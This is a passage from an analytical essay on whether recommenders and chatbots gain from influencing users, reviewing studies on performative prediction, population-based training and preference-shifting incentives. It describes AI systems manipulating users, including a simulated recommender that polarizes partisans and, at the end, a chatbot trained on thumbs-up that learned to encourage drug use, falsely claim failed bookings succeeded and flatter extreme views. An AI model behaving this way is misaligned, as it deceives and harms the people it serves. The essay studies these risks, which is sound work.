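
A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. If the average opinion among 1,000 users shifts by one point, everyone may have moved by one point, or 20 people may have moved by 50 points each and the rest not at all. Performative power is the same in both cases, although the second could be much more serious for those 20 people.

Opposite effects can cancel out as well. Suppose a feed made half of its users ten points more conservative and the other half ten points more liberal. The average opinion would stay the same, so an experiment that compared only averages would find no effect. Performative power over opinions would still be at least ten points, because it averages the size of each person's change, regardless of direction. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't observe how the same person would have turned out with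 a different feed, but they can look for signs of it by measuring polarization or comparing subgroups.

On X, Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn, however, that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably. Chatbots seem to persuade different groups more evenly. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI models had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it less than half a point more persuasive on average.

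These results count against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about rare vulnerabilities. If one user in 500 were unusually easy to influence, and such people were spread evenly across age groups and parties, comparing those groups would not reveal them. A system that learned to recognize these people could influence them far more than it influences the average user.

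### Influence without gain

Even a large effect on people doesn't show that a system benefited from it. Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on how much an operator can gain by steering people as well as learning from them. Compare a model that the operator trains in the ordinary way on existing data with the performatively optimal one. After deployment, the loss of the first exceeds the loss of the second by at most

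4 × L × P

where P is performative power and L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. If P is close to zero, steering can bring almost no benefit. If P is large, the limit is loose, and the actual gain may be anything from zero upwards. The limit also applies only if P measures the data that enter the loss. For a feed trained to predict clicks, power over political opinions matters only as far as those opinions change what people click.

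The experiment on X illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a platform gains from changing its users' opinions. Turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made some opinions more conservative. But posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and their popularity alone could explain the extra engagement. To show that X gained from the change in opinions, researchers would have to find that users became more active because their opinions had changed.

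Stray and colleagues found that rankings designed to influence people in the same way on every platform can raise engagement on one and lower it on another. Under their rankings, people spent about 0.3 minutes more per day on X, but about 0.4 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. An operator that cared only about time spent would have kept the new rankings on X and removed them from Facebook and Reddit.

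## Side effects and incentives to influence

Suppose one of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested increased the time people spent on X, and X adopted it for that reason. Any softening of users' political views would then be a side effect. But if softer views kept people on X for longer, and a training process produced the ranking because of that effect, the change in views would help explain why the ranking exists. The measurements could look the same in both cases.

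*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. He would have started the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so its destruction is a side effect. If the insurer had been certain to pay anyway, Bob would have had no reason to start the fire.

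For software, we look at how training produced the behavior, rather than at reasons like Bob's. Influence on people is a side effect if training would have produced the same behavior even if the influence didn't raise the system's score. It is incentivized if training produced the behavior partly because the influence raised the score. The argument from today's systems to capable planners depends on incentivized influence, because better optimization should make a system better at whatever raises its score. Side effects may also grow, for example because more people use a system, but better optimization alone is no reason to expect that.

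### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Besides hidden, revealed and pursued incentives, Krueger and colleagues distinguish present incentives from absent ones. An incentive for a behavior is absent if the behavior would not improve the system's performance. In their example of a present incentive, a news service's software scores better if readers who are hard to predict leave.

| Incentive | Example |
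|---|---|
| Absent | All types of reader are equally easy to predict, so losing some of them doesn't help. |
| Present but hidden | Some types are harder to predict, but training never registers how a recommendation affects who comes back. |
| Revealed but not pursued | An added selection step favors versions that lose these readers, but learning which stories drive them away is too difficult. |
| Pursued | The software has learned which stories drive these readers away, and it recommends them. |

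Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behavior, so the news service might still drive readers away by accident. A system with no incentive to change people also has no incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this, because they don't want software to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives and intent separately, which is useful because it is much easier to show that an incentive exists than that a system acts on it. When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it is also hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or was revealed and the learner failed to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

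### Two tests from 2020

The learners in these tests were tiny, even by 2020 standards. In the first test, the learner forecasts two random numbers each round. Both numbers average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round, which makes it trivial to predict.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Forecasting 0 for both then gives an average loss of 2 per round. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its share of the loss from 1 to 1.25 but removes the first number's share from the next round onwards, so the total falls to 1.25. A learner that accepts a worse forecast now to make a later target easier fails the test, because its designers wanted it to predict the numbers, not change them.

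Ordinary training, which adjusts each forecast to reduce the current error, passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. It judged each learner only by its result in the last round of the interval. A learner whose forecast had drifted above 0.5 had already made that round easier for itself, so the method tended to copy it. With large populations, learners often failed the test.

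The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other ("defecting"), although both would do better if they cooperated. Here an agent plays against its own previous move, and its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

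Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the agent myopically, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failing this test, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own situation later.

Ordinary myopic training passed again, but adding population-based training often led to cooperation, which counted as a failure, even though the rewards were unchanged. Failures were more common in larger populations, which were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals between copying steps, which gave the method more chances to copy that learner.

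Some learners cooperated even when the interval was a single round, too short for selection to add up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favored cooperators because actions were correlated across rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which earns it 0, while a habitual defector earns −½. To separate the two explanations, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the sum of rewards over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, so a longer time scale can reveal the incentive by itself.

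They tested the correlation with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They again set it to ignore later rewards. If the agent's previous move were cooperation half the time, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move mostly sees two cells of the table, −½ for defecting twice in a row and 0 for cooperating twice in a row, which makes cooperation look better than it is.

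In three of five runs, Q-learning failed, and the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those five, it failed in ten. These failures depended on a contrived start, in which each agent had an artificial memory of a loss from defecting and its previous move was set to cooperation. Without this start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The Q-learning agents cooperated because their estimates credited the current move with rewards that the previous move had produced, not because they had learned that cooperation brings later rewards. This shows that behavior can look far-sighted even when training takes no account of future rewards, but it is more a quirk of one algorithm than a warning about planners. The result with population-based training matters more because it didn't need an artificial memory and because developers routinely compare versions of a model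 and keep the best.

### The toy news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article a reader would click and put one at the top of the page. Seeing an article there always increased that reader type's interest in similar articles. Readers became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

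With population-based training, which here selected for accuracy, the recommenders learned faster and became more accurate. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused less shift than ordinary ones when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

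That reading is plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate. An audience of one type of reader is easier to predict, so a recommender may be accurate partly because it has already narrowed its audience. The 60% threshold would then be partly a result of the extra shift rather than a level of skill that a learner must reach first. The threshold also doesn't carry over to real recommenders, whose accuracy measures something different.

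A more basic limit is that the researchers built the shift into the environment. Every recommendation changed the simulated readers, whatever the recommender had learned, so the experiment is not evidence that news software changes real readers, or by how much. The collapse to one type of reader also doesn't show that anything was pursuing that outcome. The evidence for an incentive is the difference between recommenders with and without the selection step. This difference supports the claim that if recommendations change an audience, and some audiences are easier to predict, then selecting for accuracy can enlarge the change.

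The difference also depended on the simulation's settings. It held up when the audience started fairly evenly mixed and when readers came and went faster than their interests changed. A service whose readers stay for years while their tastes drift might behave differently.

### Carroll's objections and Ammann's reply

Ammann's post on value change describes an assistant that narrows a person's diet to burger and fries. In a comment, Micah Carroll, lead author of *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, shares the worry that AI systems will change what people value, but thinks Ammann has described the wrong mechanism.

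He is right that systems need not gain from predictability. A system could gain by making someone's wants less stable, as long as they kept changing within a range where almost anything it offered scored well. Anyone who looks only for narrowing tastes will miss some incentivized influence and may mistake some side effects for it. But the general worry remains, because his objection is about the direction of the influence, not whether systems have an incentive to exert it.

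Carroll next argues that most recommenders are myopic, so they can't be working to make users more predictable next year. He discusses popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favor items that are already popular, which reduces the variety of what people see. Researchers have mostly studied it as a side effect of optimizing for immediate engagement, and he compares it to how the arrival of television changed the way people produce and consume information. If he is right, even a large popularity bias is poor evidence that systems act on incentives to reshape people.

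This describes today's industry less well than it did in 2023. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) still describes training on immediate feedback as common and large-scale use of reinforcement learning as rare. But when its policy, trained to maximize reward over a whole session, was tested on a video platform, the number of videos users watched for longer than ten seconds rose by 15.8%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a system trained for long-run value raised weekly retention by 0.021% on the short-video feed of the Chinese company Kuaishou, which considers even so small a gain highly significant at its size.

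Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe the industry's move towards long-term engagement, which Denton and colleagues also noted. Their system rewards recommendations for what users do later in a session, and Pinterest has deployed it in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. These results make Carroll's point less reassuring, because he expects this kind of training to produce incentivized influence, though none of them shows that the systems gained by changing anyone's tastes.

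Ammann agreed that recommenders were myopic, but replied that whether an influence counts as incentivized depends on where one draws the optimizer's boundary. A recommender may optimize one step ahead while the company around it plans much further ahead. She also described a future in which AI has so closely integrated and accelerated the economy that the economy as a whole does the optimizing, even if no single system does.

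The experiments with population-based training support her claim about the company, since selection among myopic learners was enough to reveal the incentive. A company that keeps whichever click predictor has the best retention is selecting in a similar way. The experiments show that such pressure is possible, but not that it is strong. It depended on large populations and frequent selection, whereas a company may compare only a few versions and wait weeks for the results.

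Her claim about the economy is harder to assess because an economy has no single score and no selection step that anyone could switch off for comparison. A company's retention target is a definite score, and an investigator can find out which versions the company kept and why. Until someone specifies a score and a selection step for the economy, her claim is a suggestion about where incentives might come from, not evidence that they operate.

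Carroll also considers performative prediction a misleading way to frame the whole problem. One formal reason is that the theory compares models by the data that a single deployment produces, while people's values change over many interactions. Reinforcement learning already covers many steps and includes people's reactions in what the system optimizes. Carroll is right about this, and the experiments above are easier to describe using rewards over time than using stable and optimal models. Performative power is still a useful measure, and Carroll accepts it as a policy tool.

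His other reason is that the lens leads people to blame profit-seeking firms. A company with entirely good intentions would still have to tell its system which changes in people's values are acceptable, and nobody knows how to specify that. If the company got this wrong, a system trained on long-term results could learn to cause harmful changes that nobody wanted. Removing the profit motive would therefore not solve the problem, and if Ammann is right about companies, making every model myopic would not solve it either.

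### Changing what influence pays

To test whether a system's influence is incentivized, researchers can change how much the system gains from it. Incentivized influence should grow when the system gains more and vanish when it gains nothing, while a side effect should stay roughly the same. The cooperation under population-based training behaved like incentivized influence. It mostly disappeared when Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, which passes the benefit of a learner's cooperation to other learners.

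*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise version of the condition in which the gain disappears. It compares the policy a recommender learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence.

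This version requires training the system again, because a finished system may keep influencing people even after it no longer gains from doing so. Ward and colleagues offer a quicker test for finished systems: guarantee an outcome and see whether the behavior changes. They apply it to software that had learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the player, the software ignored it and still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its aim. Software trained with coins in many places did change its behavior.

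The quick test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. A change in behavior is good evidence of an incentive only if the gain is the only thing that changed.

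Testing this for popularity bias would mean varying the later benefit of users having more uniform tastes. A recommender trained only on the next click should favor popular items just as much whether that benefit is large or zero, which would make the narrowing of tastes a side effect, as Carroll says. He bases this on how such systems work and cites no experiment that varied the benefit. The answer could be different for the company. If it repeatedly kept versions of the recommender that made users' tastes more uniform because those versions scored better over several months, removing that advantage should change which versions it keeps.

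Clickbait involves both kinds of influence. The headline gets someone to click now, and the system gains from the click, so clickbait should become rarer if clicks stop counting. Carroll points out that it may also make the same person harder to predict later. A myopic system gains nothing from that change and may even lose by it, so the change is a side effect. Whether clickbait is incentivized therefore depends on which effect is meant.

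Simulations suggest that a recommender trained for long-term engagement may exploit lasting changes in its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a recommender trained over many steps reached an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for a myopic one. Both drew users' preferences towards the same place, but the long-term system did so much more strongly. When the same content was scored by users' initial preferences, the long-term system got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99, so the long-term system's advantage came mainly from users whose tastes had changed.

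The shift under the myopic system is a side effect, since it could not gain from later changes. The additional shift points to an incentive but does not prove one, because a longer horizon can affect recommendations in other ways. Carroll and his co-authors also acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-term system would act on its incentive.

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans comes closer to a clean test because it includes a user whose preferences the recommender gains nothing by shifting. Their system made a sequence of 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and was rewarded for clicks. Partisan users became more attached to their own side when they saw material from the other side. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they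 rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, it recommended what that user already preferred.

The provocation appeared only where it could increase reward, as expected if the influence was incentivized. The gain may have been small, since a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stayed with the most successful source received similar rewards. Yet repeated training runs produced the polarizing strategy. Like Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans built the users' reactions into the simulation, so their result shows what a learner does when users react this way, but not how often real users do.

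On a real platform, nobody can stop people from changing. A company could approximate the test by training one version of a recommender on users' actual engagement and another on the engagement that their earlier tastes would predict. But people also develop new interests for reasons unrelated to the recommender. A user who took up politics after an election would make the two versions diverge even if neither had influenced that user.

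## What longer planning and greater influence add

Tests like these can show whether a system gains from influencing people, but not how that gain changes as systems plan further ahead and influence people more. According to Premise 3, the incentive grows and training finds it more easily. Planning horizon and influence need to be considered separately because a system can have one without the other. We can study influence alone using the forecaster from the first section.

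### A forecaster that can reduce the scatter

The forecaster announces a number θ, and the average outcome becomes 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining settles at 2, which is also the best announcement as long as the scatter around the average never changes. Suppose now that higher announcements also make people behave more alike, so that the variance of the outcomes is 5 − cθ. The number c measures the forecaster's influence on the scatter. The average squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between the announcement and the average:

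PR(θ) = 5 − cθ + (1 − 0.5θ)²

The stable forecast is still 2, because retraining only matches the forecast to the average. The risk at this forecast is 5 − 2c. If the forecaster announces 2 + x instead, the variance falls by cx. But the average rises by only 0.5x, so the forecast misses it by 0.5x, which adds 0.25x² to the risk. The net gain, cx − 0.25x², is largest when x = 2c. The best steering forecast is therefore 2 + 2c, which lowers the risk by c².

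| | c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the stable forecast, 2 | 4.80 | 3 |
| Best steering forecast | 2.2 | 4 |
| Risk of the best steering forecast | 4.79 | 2 |
| Gain from steering | 0.01 | 1 |
| Outcomes needed per forecast to detect the gain | about 3.7 million | about 100 |

With ten times the influence, each unit of exaggeration gains ten times as much and the best amount of exaggeration is ten times larger, so the total gain is a hundred times larger. The last row assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution and that a company compares the average errors of the two forecasts until the gain is twice its standard error. In this example, a company that chose between versions this way would probably miss the incentive when its influence is weak but would soon find it when its influence is strong.

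A learner that models people's responses can learn from less data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes a method that first estimates how the data change with the model, then picks the model that would do best if the estimate were right. The paper proves that, for one simple class of responses, the method needs significantly fewer samples than general-purpose trial and error.

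With c = 0.1, a forecaster that knew the variance changed linearly with its forecast could announce 0 for a while and then 10. The variances would be 5 and 4, and about 330 outcomes at each forecast would be enough to detect the difference. But 10 is a very poor forecast, since the average outcome would be only 6. At a gain of 0.01 per forecast, it would take more than half a million forecasts to make up for the experiment's losses. Even with a good method, then, this weak influence would be worth exploiting only over a long horizon.

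Steering can also make a system's data misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, an app's existing users fulfill its predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The app's success with existing users is then a poor guide to how it will do with new ones.

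### Why the square is not a general law

The gain grows as the square of c because of the loss function and because the forecaster can exaggerate without limit. If it could announce no more than 2.5, the gain for any c above 0.25 would be 0.5c − 0.0625, which is linear in c. In the biased-coin example, where μ was 0.1, doubling the influence strength ε from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the gain by almost seven. Hardt and colleagues proved that the gain is at most 4 × L × P, where P is performative power, so if L is fixed, the gain can't keep growing as the square of P.

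Miller and colleagues give an example in which the gain has a threshold. In a simple version of it, a system announces θ, the outcome is exactly z = εθ, and the loss is

½(θ − z)² − ½z²

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards extreme outcomes, as a news feed's score might if strong reactions counted as engagement. Substituting εθ for z gives a performative risk of (½ − ε)θ². When ε is below ½, the best announcement is 0 and steering gains nothing. When ε is above ½, 0 is the worst announcement, and the system does best by announcing a value as far from 0 as it can, in either direction. If θ can range from −10 to 10, steering gains nothing at ε = 0.4 but lowers the risk by 10 at ε = 0.6.

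Ordinary retraining multiplies the announcement by ε each round, so in both cases the announcement approaches 0. At ε = 0.6, retraining leads to the worst possible result even though every retrained model fits its data well. This matters for reading today's evidence as a trend, because someone who measured the gain at ε = 0.3 and 0.4 and extrapolated would predict no gain at 0.6.

Standard checks wouldn't reveal that a forecaster could reduce its error by influencing events, either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated and still have nearly the highest squared error possible. Calibration means, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To reduce its squared error, the forecaster would have to make events more predictable.

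A system's influence also depends on how many others share its audience. Hardt and colleagues consider firms with the same loss function and equal shares of the audience, each choosing the best model given what the others do. As the number of firms grows, their models approach the stable one. In this setup, the forecaster with c = 1 would announce 4 as a monopolist, about 2.67 as one of two competitors and 2.11 as one of ten. If the ten colluded, perhaps because they had the same owners, they would all announce 4. An increase in systems' total influence over people therefore doesn't strengthen every system's incentive, because competitors may divide that influence.

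### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Studying horizons requires a model in which people change over many steps. Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell and their co-authors provide one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some situation s, takes an action a, moves to a new situation and receives a reward under a fixed rule. Carroll and his co-authors add the person's state of mind, m, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person rates what happens. The system's actions can change m, and the reward depends on m:

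Total = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; mₜ)

The person rates each step according to their state of mind at the time. The paper calls the total of these ratings real-time reward, and argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximize it, since a click records what the user wants at that moment.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards are:

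| Bob's state of mind | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state, so the first act of influence gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100. Over n steps, influencing him at every step gives a total reward of 100n − 200, and doing nothing gives 10n. The totals are 0 and 20 after two steps, and 100 and 30 after three, so constant influence gives more reward than doing nothing only when there are more than two steps. If later rewards are discounted over an unlimited horizon, it gives more when the discount factor γ is above 0.55.

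The break-even point depends heavily on what the system could earn by leaving Bob alone. If leaving him alone earned 90 per step, influencing him would earn more in total only over more than 20 steps. At 100 or more per step, influencing him would never earn more.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the influence is harmful. The paper uses the same rewards for an example in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She dislikes the nudges at first but wants them once she is energized. A system that maximizes total reward would treat Bob's and Diana's cases the same way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on this model to argue that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Whether an influence incentive is a reason for concern depends on how we judge the particular change.

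### When a long enough horizon guarantees influence

Carroll and his co-authors prove a more general result, Theorem 1, for a restricted class of cases. The person has two possible states of mind, natural (m₀) and influenced (m₁). There are finitely many situations and actions, and the result of each action is certain. The person reaches m₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a situation it can reach. After that, the person can never return to m₀.

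Let r̄(π, s, m) be the long-run average reward per step when the system follows policy π, a rule for choosing actions, from situation s and state of mind m. Let s₀ be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the influence, and Π₀ the set of policies that never influence the person. The theorem's condition is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, m₁) > max over π₀ in Π₀ of r̄(π₀, s₀, m₀)

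If the system can earn more reward per step in the long run after influencing the person than it ever could without influencing them, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a recurring gain. Reaching the influenced state takes a fixed number of steps, so the system can lose only a limited amount on the way. Afterwards it gains at least some fixed amount per step, and over enough steps the total exceeds any limited loss. The same reasoning applies to the earlier news feed, where even weak influence on a reader's tastes produces a net gain after 101 visits.

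The planning horizon needed for influence to be worthwhile can be very long. If exerting influence first reduces reward by 1,000 units and then adds 0.01 per step, it takes 100,000 steps to make up the loss. A system with a shorter horizon would lose reward overall by exerting it.

The theorem also requires that the person can't revert, which is a strong condition. Bob's case doesn't meet it, because he reverts as soon as the system does nothing. Influencing him still earns more reward than doing nothing, since the system can renew the influence at each step and be rewarded for doing so. But if Bob always reverted after one step under influence, whatever the system did, each cycle would lose 100 and gain 100, for a total of 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Influence would then earn less over any horizon. If the change lasted two steps, each cycle would earn 100 over three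 steps, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so influence would again earn more.

In practice, influence often fades, as most of the opinion change did in the chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A system would have to keep renewing such changes to gain from them over the long term. Self-sustaining habits or loyalties come closer to the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the gain comes from the change in the person. The influencing action might also move the system into a more rewarding situation, which could account for the whole gain. The change in the person would then be a side effect in the sense of the previous section. The paper's definition of an incentive deliberately includes such cases, so a result about its "influence incentives" doesn't always show that a system benefits from the influence itself.

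### When foresight removes an incentive

A longer planning horizon can also remove the incentive for harmful influence, as it does in this example of clickbait. Suppose a reader clicks on ordinary news 60% of the time and on a clickbait headline 80% of the time, but after one clickbait headline is disillusioned and clicks on anything only 30% of the time. A recommender that counts only the next click shows clickbait. Over ten visits, though, opening with clickbait brings 0.8 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.5 expected clicks, while showing only news brings 10 × 0.6 = 6.

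A recommender that counts exactly ten visits still has a small incentive to show clickbait. It does best by showing news on the first nine visits and clickbait on the tenth, when clickbait can't harm any later visit that counts. A recommender that looks two visits ahead and recalculates at every visit never shows clickbait, because clickbait always scores better on the second of those visits than on the first, so the recommender keeps postponing it.

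Carroll and his co-authors report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded. They also warn that a longer horizon may allow a system to discover how to make users addicted. Influence that takes 50 steps can't occur during training if each training run lasts only 20. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one harmful kind of influence and introduce another. They say it is an open question whether real recommenders discover the harmful long-term kinds.

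Influence may be the better policy only over a middle range of horizons, as with the earlier reader who tired of the feed. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an experiment that compared horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence at either.

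### How a short-sighted recommender can approach long-term planning

A recommender's horizon may be longer than its design suggests. According to Carroll and his co-authors, YouTube in 2016 chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch during the whole session. The system was nominally myopic, because it made one choice at a time without planning later ones. But the predicted watch time included the effects of everything that happened later in the session.

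Suppose a feed predicts total clicks over a reader's remaining visits and shows whichever story has the highest prediction. Readers click on a plain story 60% of the time and on a provocative one 40% of the time. Two provocative stories in a row change a reader's tastes, so that the reader clicks on any later story 80% of the time. A single provocative story has no lasting effect. The first version of the feed shows plain stories, apart from a few provocative ones that it tries at random.

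In the data from that version, opening with a provocative story appears to reduce clicks. Over ten visits, it yields 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8 clicks, while showing only plain stories yields 6. But a few readers happen to have just seen one provocative story. Showing them a second yields 0.4 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.8 clicks over the remaining nine visits, compared with 5.4 for plain stories. After retraining, the feed therefore shows these readers a second provocative story.

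As a result, in the next batch of data, a second provocative story usually follows the first, and a reader who starts that way gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.2 clicks in total. After another round of retraining, the feed opens with a provocative story for everyone. It now follows a two-step plan, although each version only picked the story with the highest number.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this procedure policy iteration. Each retraining estimates how well the current policy would do after each possible action, and choosing the action with the highest estimate improves the policy. Carroll and his co-authors argue that with accurate enough estimates, the process converges to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. They suggest treating the longest period covered by a system's metrics as the system's effective horizon. A system trained on session length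 would then have no incentive to cause changes whose benefits appear only next month, while one trained on monthly retention might.

Retraining can teach a feed to steer its readers, even though it took the forecaster only as far as the stable announcement of 2. The feed's data show what readers did after different stories, so they contain evidence about the effects of the feed's own actions. The forecaster's data contain the outcomes of only one announcement, which leaves nothing to compare them with.

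This weakens Carroll's earlier objection that most recommenders are myopic, at least for those that companies retrain on long-term metrics. He and his co-authors add that their model oversimplifies real systems. Long-term effects are hard to estimate, users and content change between rounds, and platforms often filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. Nobody has yet studied how much these factors reduce the effect in practice. The toy feed might never find the two-step plan if it lacked either random trials or a record of which stories each reader has just seen.

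### What the objective counts

Bob's break-even point of more than two steps applies only to real-time reward. If Bob instead rates the whole interaction at the end, from his state of mind at that point, influencing him increases the reward even over a single step, because it turns him into someone who approves of the influence. Carroll and his co-authors compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response after reading it. If every step is rated from Bob's initial state of mind, showing him conspiracy theories lowers the reward by 100 each time and is never worthwhile.

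Maximizing reward according to a person's initial preferences doesn't always remove influence incentives. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximizes reward according to his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

Real-time reward can even favor influence that the person rejects in every state of mind. In another of the paper's examples, a person in state A gives 5 when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. In state B, which the influence brings about, they give 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. The person prefers inaction in both states but rates each option 20 points higher in state B, so the system can earn more by moving them there without providing anything they like better. Over ten steps,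 doing nothing throughout earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and doing nothing at the last step earns 185.

In other settings, planning adds very little because influence happens anyway. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models tastes that move towards content a person likes and away from content they dislike. A rating of 1 means an item matches the person's tastes perfectly. Suppose a recommender keeps showing one item that starts with a rating of 0.5, and the model's rate of taste change is set to 0.1. The rating rises to about 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. Over 1,000 recommendations, the ratings add up to more than 99% of the highest possible total without any planning. Planning further ahead could hardly raise that total, even though the person's tastes have changed greatly.

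Dean and Morgenstern then change the recommender's objective to keeping the person's tastes close to where they began. If the recommender knows those tastes and has varied enough content, it can choose a mix of items whose effects on them roughly cancel out. The person is as easy to influence as before, but the system now scores better by leaving their tastes almost unchanged.

Premise 3 is therefore right that longer horizons open up routes to influence that a short-sighted system can't use, but it is too strong if it means that the incentive to use them always grows. Whether influence benefits the system depends on what the system must give up to make a change, how long the change lasts and what the objective measures. Theorem 1 supports the premise most clearly when the system gives up little to make a permanent change that raises its reward at every later step.

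## Whether trained models act on incentives to influence people and evaluators

The next step in the argument depends on premise 4, which claims that training will lead systems to pursue the gains that influence offers. The learners in the earlier simulations were small and started without habits, whereas language models already have habits when training on a score begins. Developers first train them on human writing and usually then train them to be helpful and harmless. Further training has to overcome some of these habits before a model will manipulate anyone.

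Language models can also influence more than an audience. A chatbot can influence the user who rates it. A model in training can tailor its output to its grader, the program or person that scores that output. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, can alter its surroundings, for example by switching off a monitoring system. A model that does one of these won't necessarily do the others.

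### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played its users. In each round, these simulated users gave a thumbs-up to conversations they especially liked and a thumbs-down to those they especially disliked. Training then made the approved kinds of answer more likely, and the updated model went into the next round.

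| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that they badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking had failed, an error they couldn't see | To claim success, ignore the failed attempt or talk them out of the trip |
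| Advice on a risky choice | The rest of the conversation, if they made the harmful choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more of them made that choice |
| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

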